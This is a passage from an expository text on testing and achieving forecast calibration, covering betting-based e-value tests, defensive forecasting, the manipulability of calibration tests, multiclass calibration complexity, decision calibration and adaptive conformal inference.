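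Suppose the Skeptic stops betting as soon as it has 20, and let c be the probability that this happens within T rounds. Its expected capital is still 1, because stopping doesn't make a fair game unfair. The runs that reach 20 contribute at least 20c to the expectation, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So 20c is at most 1, and c is at most 5%. The bound is the same for every T, which gives Ville's inequality:

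$$P\Bigl(\sup_t K_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha\Bigr)\le\alpha$$

An observer can therefore watch the capital after every round and reject the forecasts at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who updates her prediction model and plans to check it after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months and tests the forecasts then, the p-value is invalid, because the data influenced when she stopped. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may hide the first. Suppose she says 30% every day, and the event happens on half the days until the end of June and on a tenth of them afterwards. The frequency for the year is about 30%, so a test of the total wouldn't reject her forecasts. The capital of the Skeptic in the example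 would have passed 20 in early February, and later losses don't cancel that rejection.

The Skeptic has to guess how the forecasts are wrong. If the event happens 35% of the time, a forecast of 30% is too low, but a Skeptic who bets on 50% will usually lose its money. Its expected capital still grows by almost 5% per round, because a few runs with enormous gains raise the average. Henzi and colleagues therefore judge a bet by the expected logarithm of the capital, which describes a typical run better. By this measure the best choice is q = 0.35, and even then the Skeptic needs about 520 rounds for its capital to reach 20.

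A Skeptic who doesn't know the direction of the error can bet half its capital on the forecasts being too low and half on their being too high, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. In the example, the first half must then grow by a factor of 40, which takes about 43 rounds instead of 35. The Skeptic can also estimate q as it goes, as long as it uses only earlier outcomes.

Delayed outcomes raise the e-value that the test requires. When forecasts are made seven days ahead, the Skeptic must place several bets before learning the result of the first, and the results may depend on each other. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a threshold of e·ln(k)/α, where e is about 2.718 and outcomes arrive k steps after the forecast, with k at least 2. For forecasts seven days ahead, tested at the 5% level, the e-value must reach about 106.

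### Two tests in use

Arnold and colleagues design bets for forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as one for tomorrow's temperature. If such forecasts are calibrated, the temperature falls below their 10% point on 10% of days, below their 20% point on 20% of days, and so on. A Skeptic who suspects that the distributions are too narrow bets that the temperature will land in the lowest or highest fifth of the forecast distribution. Its capital might grow by half when this happens and shrink by a third otherwise. The bet is fair if these fifths contain 40% of the outcomes. If they contain 60%, the capital reaches 20 after about 37 days.

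For yes-or-no events, medical researchers often use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compares the expected and actual counts in each. Henzi and colleagues show how much the result depends on the bins. Using records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, they predicted who would default, recalibrated the predictions, and tested them on 6,000 of the customers. Eighty reasonable ways of forming the bins gave p-values from 0.00 to 0.91 for the same forecasts, so a researcher could get either conclusion by choosing the bins.

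Their own test replaces the bins with a bet:

1. Split the test data at random into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a curve that gives the actual frequency of the event for each stated probability and never decreases.
3. On the other half, bet against each forecast, using the value of the curve as q.
4. Repeat this for many random splits and average the results.

The original predictions gave an e-value of 7 × 10^28, so they were clearly miscalibrated. Recalibration reduced the e-value to 20.04, and a more stable form of recalibration reduced it to 6.14. The value of 20.04 shouldn't count as a strong rejection, since repeating the test with new random splits gave values mostly between 16 and 27.

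This test has lower power, so it misses more real errors. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, it rejected at most 1% of the time, although its level allowed 5%. It needed over 2,000 observations to detect slight errors reliably, and Henzi and colleagues designed it for samples of a fixed size. The lower power seems acceptable when data are plentiful, because the older test often rejects forecasts that are good enough in practice.

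### Evidence, or a record of what a bettor could have won

The 5% level is a probability calculated on the assumption that each outcome is drawn with its stated probability. If a weather forecaster claims that the outcomes it forecasts are drawn this way, a capital of 20 is evidence against the claim.

An adversary doesn't draw outcomes from the stated probabilities, and everyone involved may know this from the start. When a supplier works overtime because a forecast was high, nobody learns anything new from rejecting the hypothesis that outcomes follow the stated probabilities. A capital of 20 then measures only how exploitable the forecasts were, since someone who bet at the stated odds would have multiplied their money by 20. Either a poor Forecaster or a competent one with a determined opponent could produce this result.

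This record is still informative about calibration, because capital and calibration are related on every sequence of outcomes. Suppose the Skeptic always stakes a fixed fraction ε of its capital on the event, where ε is at most one half. After T rounds it has

$$K_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1+\varepsilon(x_t-p_t)\bigr)$$

Since ln(1 + u) is at least u − u² when u is between −1/2 and 1/2, taking logarithms gives

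$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-p_t)\ \le\ \frac{\ln K_T}{\varepsilon T}+\varepsilon$$

If ε = 0.017 and the Skeptic's capital is below 20 after 10,000 rounds, the event's frequency can exceed the average forecast by at most about 3.5 percentage points. This bound follows from algebra and requires no assumptions about Nature. If the Skeptic bets only when the forecast is close to 0.3, a similar bound holds for those rounds. A Forecaster that keeps enough such Skeptics from getting rich is therefore calibrated, whoever chooses the outcomes.

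### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved that a Forecaster can stop the Skeptic from ever gaining if it knows how the Skeptic will bet. In each round the Skeptic announces its stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, and S must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast changes the stake only slightly. The Forecaster then chooses p as follows:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. The Skeptic has staked nothing and gains nothing.
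- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. The Skeptic gains S(1)·(x − 1), which is zero or negative.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0. The Skeptic gains S(0)·x, which is again zero or negative.

A continuous function that is never zero can't change sign, so one of these cases always applies, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't depend on how Nature chooses x, so Nature may see the forecast first, and the Forecaster doesn't need to randomize.

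The theorem turns a test into a forecasting method, which Vovk and colleagues call defensive forecasting. The forecasts are only as good as the test. If the Skeptic always bets that the forecasts are too low, the Forecaster can announce 1 in every round and never lose. If the Skeptic tests the overall average in both directions, the Forecaster can announce 1 whenever the event has happened more often than forecast and 0 whenever it has happened less often. The sum of the signed errors then never exceeds 1 in absolute value, even though every forecast is 0 or 1.

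Better forecasts require bets on each part of the probability scale. When the Skeptic spreads many small bets over the scale, their sum is roughly proportional to

$$S(p)=\sum_{i<t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-p_i)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)(x_i-p_i)$$

This is the kind of weighted sum of past misses that deterministic methods use for smooth calibration, where σ determines how quickly the weights decline. The Forecaster can find a zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1.

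Vovk and colleagues tried this with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, the forecasts almost matched those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, the defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule still gave about 0.25 after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose towards 1 but paused near 0.5, where the method had a long record of small misses from the coin tosses.

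### The adversary as a discontinuous bet

Defensive forecasting is deterministic, and Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic Forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. The two results are compatible because their adversary corresponds to a discontinuous bet. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, pair this adversary, who contradicts every forecast, with a Skeptic who stakes

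$$S(p)=\begin{cases}K/(1-p) & \text{if } p<0.5\\ -K/p & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The Skeptic's capital doubles in every round because it gains K, and it exceeds 1,000 after ten rounds. At p = 0.5 the stake jumps from almost 2K to −2K without passing through zero, so the Forecaster has no safe forecast.

If the Skeptic has to replace the jump with a steep slope, the stake is zero at some forecast on the slope, and the Forecaster announces that forecast. Nature can still contradict every forecast, but the forecasts approach 0.5, and a Skeptic who reads them with limited precision can't profit. Vovk and Shafer defend the restriction to continuous bets on the grounds that only continuous functions of real numbers are computable. A program that receives a forecast one digit at a time, as 0.4999…, may never be able to determine whether it is below 0.5. This argument is less convincing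 for published forecasts, because a model that writes 0.49 has given all the digits needed to tell that its forecast is below 0.5.

The Forecaster has to randomize around the jump if the Skeptic can use it. Suppose the Forecaster announces 0.495 or 0.505 with equal chances, and Nature must choose the outcome before the draw. If Nature plays 1, the Skeptic doubles its capital when the draw is 0.495 and loses about 98% of it when the draw is 0.505. If Nature plays 0, the two results swap. Either way, the Skeptic's expected capital grows by only about 1%, compared with 100% when Nature could see the forecast.

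The same method works whenever the Skeptic's stake jumps from positive at a to negative at a slightly higher value b. As in the two-point algorithm for calibration, the Forecaster makes the average stake zero, which leaves the Skeptic an expected gain of (b − a)·P(a)·S(a) whatever the outcome. The Forecaster can limit the expected gains to ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on by moving a and b closer together in each round. The Skeptic's expected capital then never exceeds 1 + ε.

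*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this result from the continuous one. The proof smooths the Skeptic's discontinuous bet into a continuous one, finds a safe forecast for the smoothed bet, and turns the smoothing into a random choice among nearby forecasts. The choice never requires more forecasts than there are possible outcomes, so two are enough for a yes-or-no event.

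Vovk and Shafer add a second bettor, who bets against the random number generator. They prove that the Skeptic can get rich only if this bettor also gets rich. So if the Skeptic beats a Forecaster who uses their method, either the random numbers were not random enough, or Nature could predict or see them.

### Bets on mathematics

Bets can also test probabilities for mathematical claims, whose truth isn't random. The 10^100th digit of π either is or isn't a 7, but 10% is a sensible probability for someone who can't compute the digit. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), describes an algorithm that produces such probabilities by a method closely related to defensive forecasting.

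The algorithm gives every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1 and updates the prices each day as a separate program proves more theorems. The Skeptics here are traders, efficient programs that buy and sell sentences in amounts that must vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm limits each trader's budget, adds up all their trades, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. For one yes-or-no event, it would be enough to find where the stake changes sign, but the proof uses a fixed-point theorem because it has to handle many sentences at once.

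No efficient trader can make unlimited profits against the algorithm's prices while risking only a limited amount. If no such trader can find a pattern in a sequence of digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% for later and later digits. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

### Passing the tests without knowing anything

Defensive forecasting is a problem for anyone who uses these tests to identify experts. The Forecaster needs to know the tests and the past outcomes, but nothing about the weather, the economy or whatever else it is forecasting. With randomization, the chance that the Skeptic's capital ever reaches 20 is at most (1 + ε)/20. The bound would be 5% for a Forecaster who knew the true probability of every event, so an ignorant Forecaster passes almost as reliably.

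Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem. The Skeptic can put half its capital into one betting strategy, a quarter into the next, and so on. If any one strategy earns infinite capital, the Skeptic becomes infinitely rich. So the Forecaster can pass every test in a countable list by defending against this combined bet. The list can include tests that go beyond calibration. By a theorem of Ville's, if a probability model gives an event a probability below 5%, the Skeptic can make a bet that multiplies its capital by more than 20 if the event happens.

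In *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, Lehrer (2001) had already proved this for calibration tests that use past outcomes to select days and the events to check on those days. His forecaster weights each test by the gap it has accumulated so far, then picks a forecast for which no outcome can increase the weighted total. For yes-or-no events, announcing only 0 and 1 is enough. Drawing a test at random and keeping the draw secret doesn't help the inspector, because a forecaster who knows the distribution of the draw passes almost every test that might be drawn. Vovk and Shafer report that Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003, for statistical tests of any kind, assuming that outcomes come from some probability distribution.

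Vovk and Shafer conclude that such forecasts are perhaps "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future". That is fair if the outcomes contain nothing to learn, but otherwise it undervalues the method. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. If the tests only check how often the event happens at each forecast level, always forecasting 0.5 passes. If the Skeptic also bets separately on days after a 0 and days after a 1, the misses after a 0 soon add up. To pass, the Forecaster has to learn the pattern, which it didn't know at the start, and raise its forecasts on those days towards 1. Passing therefore shows only that the forecasts reflect the patterns that the tests check.

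Manipulation also depends on feedback. A Forecaster that never learns the earlier outcomes can't correct its past errors, so its calibration must come from something else, such as knowledge of the subject or of how often similar events happen.

### Computational limits

A countable list of tests may be too large for any real Forecaster to handle. Lehrer notes that a method for passing every computable test can't be computable. This is easy to see when Forecaster is deterministic, because if a program computes the forecasts, another program can select exactly the days on which the forecast will be below 0.5. That selection is a computable test, and the usual adversary makes Forecaster fail either this test or the one for the remaining days.

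V'yugin's *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) extends this to forecasters who randomize. His algorithm uses coin tosses to generate an infinite sequence of outcomes. With probability close to one, every computable randomized forecaster fails some computable test on this sequence. The test counts only selected rounds in which the forecast falls on one side of 0.5. The total difference between forecasts and outcomes in those rounds, divided by the number of all rounds so far, is 1/16 or more infinitely often.

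This is of limited help to an inspector, because each forecaster fails a different test. These results don't protect an inspector who publishes a short list of simple tests, since a Forecaster can easily compute the combined bet. A very long list, however, detects errors slowly, even in a Forecaster who isn't trying to defend itself, because a test that receives only 1/1,024 of the Skeptic's capital has to multiply that share by 20,480 to bring the total to 20 by itself.

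### Comparing forecasters

A more promising reply is to compare the Forecaster with a rival. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, and the Forecaster says 0.5 every time. A rival who knows the pattern says 0.9 before each 1 and 0.1 before each 0. A Skeptic who uses the rival's forecast as q multiplies its capital by 1.8 in every round and passes 20 after six rounds. A general test of calibration at 0.5 would never have rejected the Forecaster's forecasts.

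The comparison works only if the Forecaster can't see the rival's probability before giving its own. The Skeptic's stake is continuous and equals zero when p = q, so a Forecaster using defensive forecasting would copy the rival's probability. It would then pass the test by using the rival's knowledge.

Arnold and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, by Henzi and Ziegel and by Choe and Ramdas, that use e-values to compare two forecasters on a score such as squared error. The results of these tests depend on both calibration and how far the forecasts are from 0.5.

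The Brier score leads to the same kind of comparison, because an ignorant Forecaster can guarantee calibration but not low refinement. A score of 0.25 is as good as anyone can expect on fair coin tosses but very bad on alternating outcomes, so to judge how much the Forecaster knows, we also need to know how well somebody else could have done.

Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, explains why tests and scores behave so differently. A forecast that is a statement about the world can turn out to be false, so one can test and reject it. A forecast that is a decision can only be better or worse than the alternatives, and one judges it by its loss. Learning theorists have methods that, in the long run, do almost as well as the best rule in a large benchmark class, whatever the outcomes. (Calibeating, which a later section explains, gives a guarantee of this kind for the refinement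 part of the score.)

Vovk points out that such comparisons suit a "small" decision maker, whose choices don't affect what happens next. The supplier in the earlier example is late with probability 0.6 − 0.5p after a published forecast of p. A Forecaster who keeps saying 70% has a Brier score of 0.39, since only 25% of deliveries are late. On that record, a rule that always says 25% would have scored 0.19. But if someone had published 25%, late deliveries would have risen to 47.5%, and the rule would have scored 0.30.

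## Outcomes with more than two values

A late delivery may arrive a day late or three weeks late, and a customer who is deciding whether to order backup stock needs to know which is more likely. A forecast of the single event "late" doesn't contain that information. When outcomes have more than two values, the form of the forecast depends on the kind of outcome:

- **One of k categories**, such as on time, slightly late or very late. The forecast is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1.
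- **Several yes-or-no events at once**, such as rain in each of k cities. The forecast is also a list of k probabilities, but they needn't add up to 1.
- **A quantity**, such as tomorrow's temperature. The forecast is a distribution over all possible values, or an interval.
- **A free-text answer**, such as the explanation of why a machine failed. Nobody has listed the possible answers, so the Forecaster can't give each one a probability.

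### Three definitions for categories

Full calibration extends the binary definition directly. In the rounds with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three categories must occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the same must hold for every other list the Forecaster uses. If m_i(p) is the number of rounds with forecast p in which category i occurred, the calibration error becomes

$$\mathrm{CalErr}(T)=\sum_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|\,m_i(p)-p_i\,n(p)\,\bigr|$$

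*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two weaker definitions. Class-by-class calibration applies to each category separately. Among rounds in which "very late" was given a 10% probability, it must happen 10% of the time, whatever the other probabilities were. Top-answer calibration applies only to the category with the highest probability in each round. Among rounds in which that probability was 60%, the top category must occur 60% of the time. Researchers use this definition most often, partly because some models report a probability only for their top answer.

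Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for on time, slightly late and very late in every round, and the actual frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The top answer, "on time", is calibrated because its forecast is 60% and it happens 60% of the time. The other two categories are each off by 20 percentage points, so the forecast fails both class-by-class and full calibration, with a calibration error of 0.4 per round.

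A check of the top answers would not reveal this problem, but it matters to a customer who pays 2 for backup stock and loses 10 if a delivery is very late and there is no backup. According to the forecast, going without backup costs 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average, so the customer doesn't order any. The actual average cost is 10 × 0.3 = 3 per order, which is more than the 2 that backup would have cost.

Top-answer calibration can even hide errors in the top answers' probabilities. Suppose a model's top answer is "on time" in half the rounds and "very late" in the other half, always with a probability of 70%. If "on time" is right 90% of the time and "very late" 50%, the model is right 70% of the time overall and counts as calibrated. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes grouping rounds by the top answer as well as its probability, which would expose both errors.

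Class-by-class calibration has a different weakness, which Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, illustrate with pictures of animals. A user who wants to know whether a picture shows a cat or a dog would add the two probabilities, but the sum may be miscalibrated even if each probability is calibrated separately. In the following example, a model uses each of three forecasts equally often:

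| Forecast (cat, dog, car, tree) | Actual frequencies | "Cat or dog", forecast | "Cat or dog", actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0.5, 0.1 | 50% | 40% |

The model assigns "cat" a probability of 10% in the first two rows, where the frequency of cats is 20% and 0%, or 10% on average. Errors cancel in the same way for every category and every stated probability, so the model is calibrated on each category separately. But it assigns "cat or dog" a probability of 20% when the frequency is 40%.

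### The cost of full calibration

*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) proves in about ten lines that randomized Forecasters can be fully calibrated for any finite number of categories. Calibration can take many rounds, however, because each forecast needs its own track record. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no event, 1,001 for five categories and 92,378 for ten. If a useful record takes 100 rounds, a Forecaster that uses all the forecasts for ten categories needs more than nine million rounds.

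Checking someone else's forecasts is hard for the same reason. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove that distinguishing a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with k, even when the samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A forecaster has an easier task than an auditor because it can choose to use only a few of the possible forecasts.

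Before 2025, the known methods placed a grid over all possible forecasts, as in the binary case, and needed about (1/ε)^k rounds to bring the error per round down to ε. The number of rounds is polynomial in 1/ε if k is fixed, but exponential in k.

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, showed that deterministic Forecasters probably need a long running time even if they aim only for weak calibration, which pools nearby forecasts gradually. They proved that if such a Forecaster could reach high accuracy in a total running time polynomial in both k and 1/ε, then approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games could also be found quickly. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists widely believe that no method finds these approximate equilibria in polynomial time.

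The proof uses a game in which the Forecaster predicts two players' moves. Each player responds almost optimally to the forecast of the other's moves, and these responses become the next outcome. To be calibrated, the Forecaster must end up with forecasts that match the responses they cause, as with the supplier whose lateness depended on the published forecast. Both players are then responding almost optimally to each other, which is an approximate equilibrium. The result doesn't rule out a running time polynomial in k for fixed ε, and it doesn't apply to Forecasters that randomize.

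*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gave the first randomized Forecaster that needs a number of rounds polynomial in k for any fixed ε. In each round it picks one of several simple forecasters at random. Each of these predicts how often each category occurs in the current stretch of time, using a different length of stretch. Suppose "on time" is the only outcome in January, "slightly late" the only one in February, and so on. A forecaster that averages over the whole year is wrong every month, but one that restarts its average each month is soon right.

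To make a forecaster fail at one time scale, Nature has to vary the frequencies between parts of the stretch. The outcomes within each part are then less varied than in the whole stretch. Entropy, which measures this variety, is at most ln k and can't fall below zero, so Nature can do this at only a limited number of time scales. With L time scales, the average error is about √(ln k / L), and L = (ln k)/ε² is enough. Since each scale is 1/ε⁴ times finer than the one before, the number of rounds is about

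$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\right)^{L}=k^{\,4\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 921, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. Peng also proved a lower bound of k^(log(1/ε)) rounds, ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponent. So if ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, the number of rounds needed grows faster than any polynomial in k.

*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) extended the approach to other kinds of forecast, but its bound for k simultaneous yes-or-no events was still exponential in k. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, removed this exponential dependence. Their algorithm needs k^(O(1/ε)) rounds, both for k categories and for k simultaneous events, where they count only the largest gap among the events for each forecast. It works as follows:

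1. After each outcome, compute a weighted average of all outcomes so far, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting with the most recent. Store the result.
2. Draw the next forecast from all the stored averages, using the same weights and again favouring the most recent.

Suppose it rained in one city on the first and third days but not the second. The stored averages are 1, 0.25 and about 0.78. The algorithm draws its next forecast at random, choosing 78% with probability 0.65, 25% with probability 0.22 and 100% with probability 0.13. With many cities, it does the same with lists of outcomes. The adversary choosing the outcomes may see these probabilities but not which forecast is drawn.

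In their main theorem, Fishelson and Mohri average the error over the announced lottery. They obtain the same rates in expectation for forecasts drawn from it. They report using Gemini 3 Deep Think, ChatGPT and Claude to help develop the proofs.

These bounds hold for the worst case. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, give a better bound for outcomes with a simple structure. They consider the probabilities from which Nature draws each outcome, and let s be the dimension of the smallest flat set that contains all of these lists. If the probabilities never change, they form a single point and s is 0. If every day is some mixture of a "normal" pattern and a "holiday" pattern, they lie on a line and s is 1. The total error is at most

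$$k^{1/(s+2)}\,T^{(s+1)/(s+2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need to know s. With ten categories and a million rounds, this is about 0.003 per round for s = 0, 0.02 for s = 1 and 0.35 for s = 9, the largest possible value. The bound is less helpful against an opponent who chooses each category without randomizing. Each list of probabilities then has a single 1 and otherwise 0s, so an opponent who uses all ten categories makes s equal to 9.

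The table compares the results, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Result | Cost of an error of ε per round | Polynomial in |
|---|---|---|
| Grid methods | (1/ε)^(O(k)) rounds | 1/ε, for fixed k |
| Hazan and Kakade | no deterministic method with total time polynomial in k and 1/ε, under a standard assumption | (impossibility result) |
| Peng | k^(O(1/ε²)) rounds | k, for fixed ε |
| Fishelson and Mohri | k^(O(1/ε)) rounds, also for simultaneous events | k, for fixed ε |
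| Huang and colleagues (categories) | k/ε^(s+2) rounds | k and 1/ε, for fixed s |

Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for multicalibration (calibration within groups of rounds). Ordinary calibration can be easier, so the bound doesn't contradict the results of Peng or of Fishelson and Mohri.

### Asking only for what a decision needs

The customer in the delivery example has only two actions, ordering backup or not ordering it. It needs the forecasts to be right on average across the times they lead it to order backup, and also across the times they lead it not to. It doesn't need them to be right on average for each possible forecast separately. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to make forecasts that meet requirements of this kind.

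The user of their algorithm supplies a list of events, each of which may depend on the forecast and on other information available beforehand. For every event on the list, the average forecast must match the frequencies of the outcomes in the rounds where the event applies. If the list has N events and an event applies in n rounds, the gap for that event is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln(k\,N\,T)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

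The number of categories and the number of events appear only inside the logarithm. The running time per round is polynomial in k, in the number of events, and in the number of rounds so far.

This is enough for the customer because the expected cost of each action is a weighted sum of the categories' probabilities. If the average forecast matches the frequencies in the rounds where the customer went without backup because of the forecast, it also gives the correct average cost of both actions in those rounds. Going without backup had the lower forecast cost in each of them, so it was in fact cheaper on average. The same argument applies to the rounds with backup. The customer therefore couldn't have done better by switching from one action to the other throughout either set of rounds, a property called no swap regret.

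The forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) violates the requirement because very late deliveries happen in 30% of the rounds without backup, not 10%. To correct this, a Forecaster has to raise its probability for "very late". Once that probability passes 20%, the customer starts ordering backup.

The algorithm can protect many customers at once, but its guarantee covers only those whose costs it is given. As in the binary case, the Forecaster has to hide a random draw from the supplier, because the customer's action changes abruptly at a threshold.

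*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) considers every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, rather than a list of users. Its Calibration Decision Loss is the most that any user facing such a decision could have gained per round by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event after that forecast. Suppose it rains 20% of the time after a forecast of 40%, and 80% of the time after a forecast of 60%. The calibration error is 0.2 per round. A user who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more loses nothing, because the correction wouldn't change their decisions, but a user with a threshold of 30% loses by taking an umbrella after every forecast of 40%, when the chance of rain is only 20%.

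If E is the calibration error per round, the decision loss lies between E² and 2E, so either both approach zero or neither does, but the decision loss can shrink faster. For yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu give a randomized algorithm whose total decision loss over T rounds is of order √T log T, whereas an adversary can force any Forecaster's total calibration error to reach order T^0.544. With more than two outcomes, a linear program can compute the decision loss of a given record in time polynomial in the number of distinct forecasts and possible outcomes, but their randomized algorithm covers only yes-or-no events.

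Another way to cover many users is to limit how many actions they have. Decision calibration, which *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) attributes to Zhao and colleagues (2021), requires the forecasts to give the right expected loss for every decision with at most a fixed number of actions. Decision calibration takes only polynomially many samples, but Gopalan and colleagues show that the computation it relies on is as hard as a learning problem that probably has no polynomial-time solution. They propose a smoother requirement that fixes the "cat or dog" problem. For every set of categories, the sum of their probabilities must be close to a calibrated forecast that the outcome is in the set. Checking this to within α takes time k^(O(1/α)), which is polynomial in k for a fixed α.

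### Distributions over a quantity

A forecast of a quantity can give the probability that the outcome will be at most z, for every value z. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, call such forecasts calibrated if these probabilities are calibrated at every threshold z. For example, on the days when the forecast gave an 80% chance of at most 20 °C, the temperature must be at most 20 °C about 80% of the time.

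Their algorithm corrects the forecasts of an existing model. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into M equal parts and runs a separate binary calibration algorithm for each. When the model gives a probability F(z), the binary algorithm for that part of the scale supplies the corrected one. For example, if outcomes fall below the model's 90% point only 70% of the time, the binary algorithm for probabilities around 90% learns to output about 70% instead. These steps don't ensure that the corrected probabilities rise with z, as they should. Noarov and colleagues note that their own method can impose this constraint.

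The correction also preserves most of the model's skill. Deshpande and colleagues measure skill with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

For any chosen ε, the corrected forecasts can be calibrated to within ε, and their average score is at most ε worse than the original model's in the long run. This holds for every bounded sequence of outcomes, with probability one over the algorithm's randomization. A Forecaster therefore can't meet both conditions by ignoring the model and giving the same calibrated distribution every day, unless the model's average score is at most ε better than that distribution's.

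Deshpande and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets and found lower calibration errors on all of them. The error fell from 0.33 to 0.12 for the energy efficiency of buildings, and from 0.25 to 0.05 for the number of comments on Facebook posts. A version without randomization had errors of 0.17 and 0.06 on the same two datasets. Nobody chose these outcomes to defeat the forecasts, so the tests don't show how much randomization would help against an opponent.

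Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, cover categories, quantities and any other compact set of outcomes with one theorem. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.) The user chooses a list of errors to track, which the theorem treats as a vector π(p, y) that depends on the forecast p and the outcome y. To check the average temperature, for instance, π is the mean of the forecast distribution minus the actual temperature. The vector must satisfy three conditions:

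- Its squared length never exceeds some number B.
- Its expected value is zero if the outcome really comes from the forecast distribution.
- It changes continuously with the forecast.

Let S be the sum of all past error vectors. In each round the Forecaster looks for a forecast whose error vector will not point in the same direction as S, whatever the outcome, meaning that the inner product of S and π(p, y) is at most zero for every y. A minimax theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists. When the new error is added, the squared length of S becomes

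$$\|S+\pi\|^2=\|S\|^2+2\langle S,\pi\rangle+\|\pi\|^2\ \le\ \|S\|^2+B$$

After T rounds, the squared length of the summed error vector is at most BT, so the average error vector has length at most √(B/T). If temperatures range over 40 degrees, B is 1,600, and the average forecast is within 0.4 degrees of the average temperature after 10,000 days. As in defensive forecasting, continuity makes randomization unnecessary, even if Nature sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

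The number of categories doesn't appear in the bound, but full calibration can still take many rounds. The bound limits the sum of the squared errors, and a sum of absolute errors can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of errors tracked. With ten categories and forecasts in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible forecasts with 10 errors each, so the factor is about 961. With B = 2, the theorem guarantees a total absolute error of at most 0.1 per round only after about 185 million rounds. Finding the right forecast can also be computationally hard, so Marx and Kuleshov offer a gradient-based search that is faster but has a weaker guarantee.

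### Intervals that adapt to their misses

Many users only need an interval that contains the outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Conformal prediction produces such intervals from any model's predictions. In its simplest form, it measures how far past outcomes were from the predictions and makes the interval just wide enough to have covered 90% of them. The standard guarantee assumes that the rounds are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, so it can fail when conditions change.

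Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove this assumption by adjusting the intervals after every round. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let α_t be the miss rate that the method aims for in round t. The interval in round t is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of past outcomes. If err_t is 1 when the interval misses the outcome and 0 when it doesn't, the update is

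$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

With the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss. If α_t falls below 0, the interval covers every possible value, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty.

These two extremes keep α_t within bounds. An interval that covers everything can't miss, so α_t rises again whenever it is below 0. An empty interval always misses, so α_t falls whenever it is above 1. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

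$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

and since the left side is bounded, so is the difference between the actual and the target number of misses:

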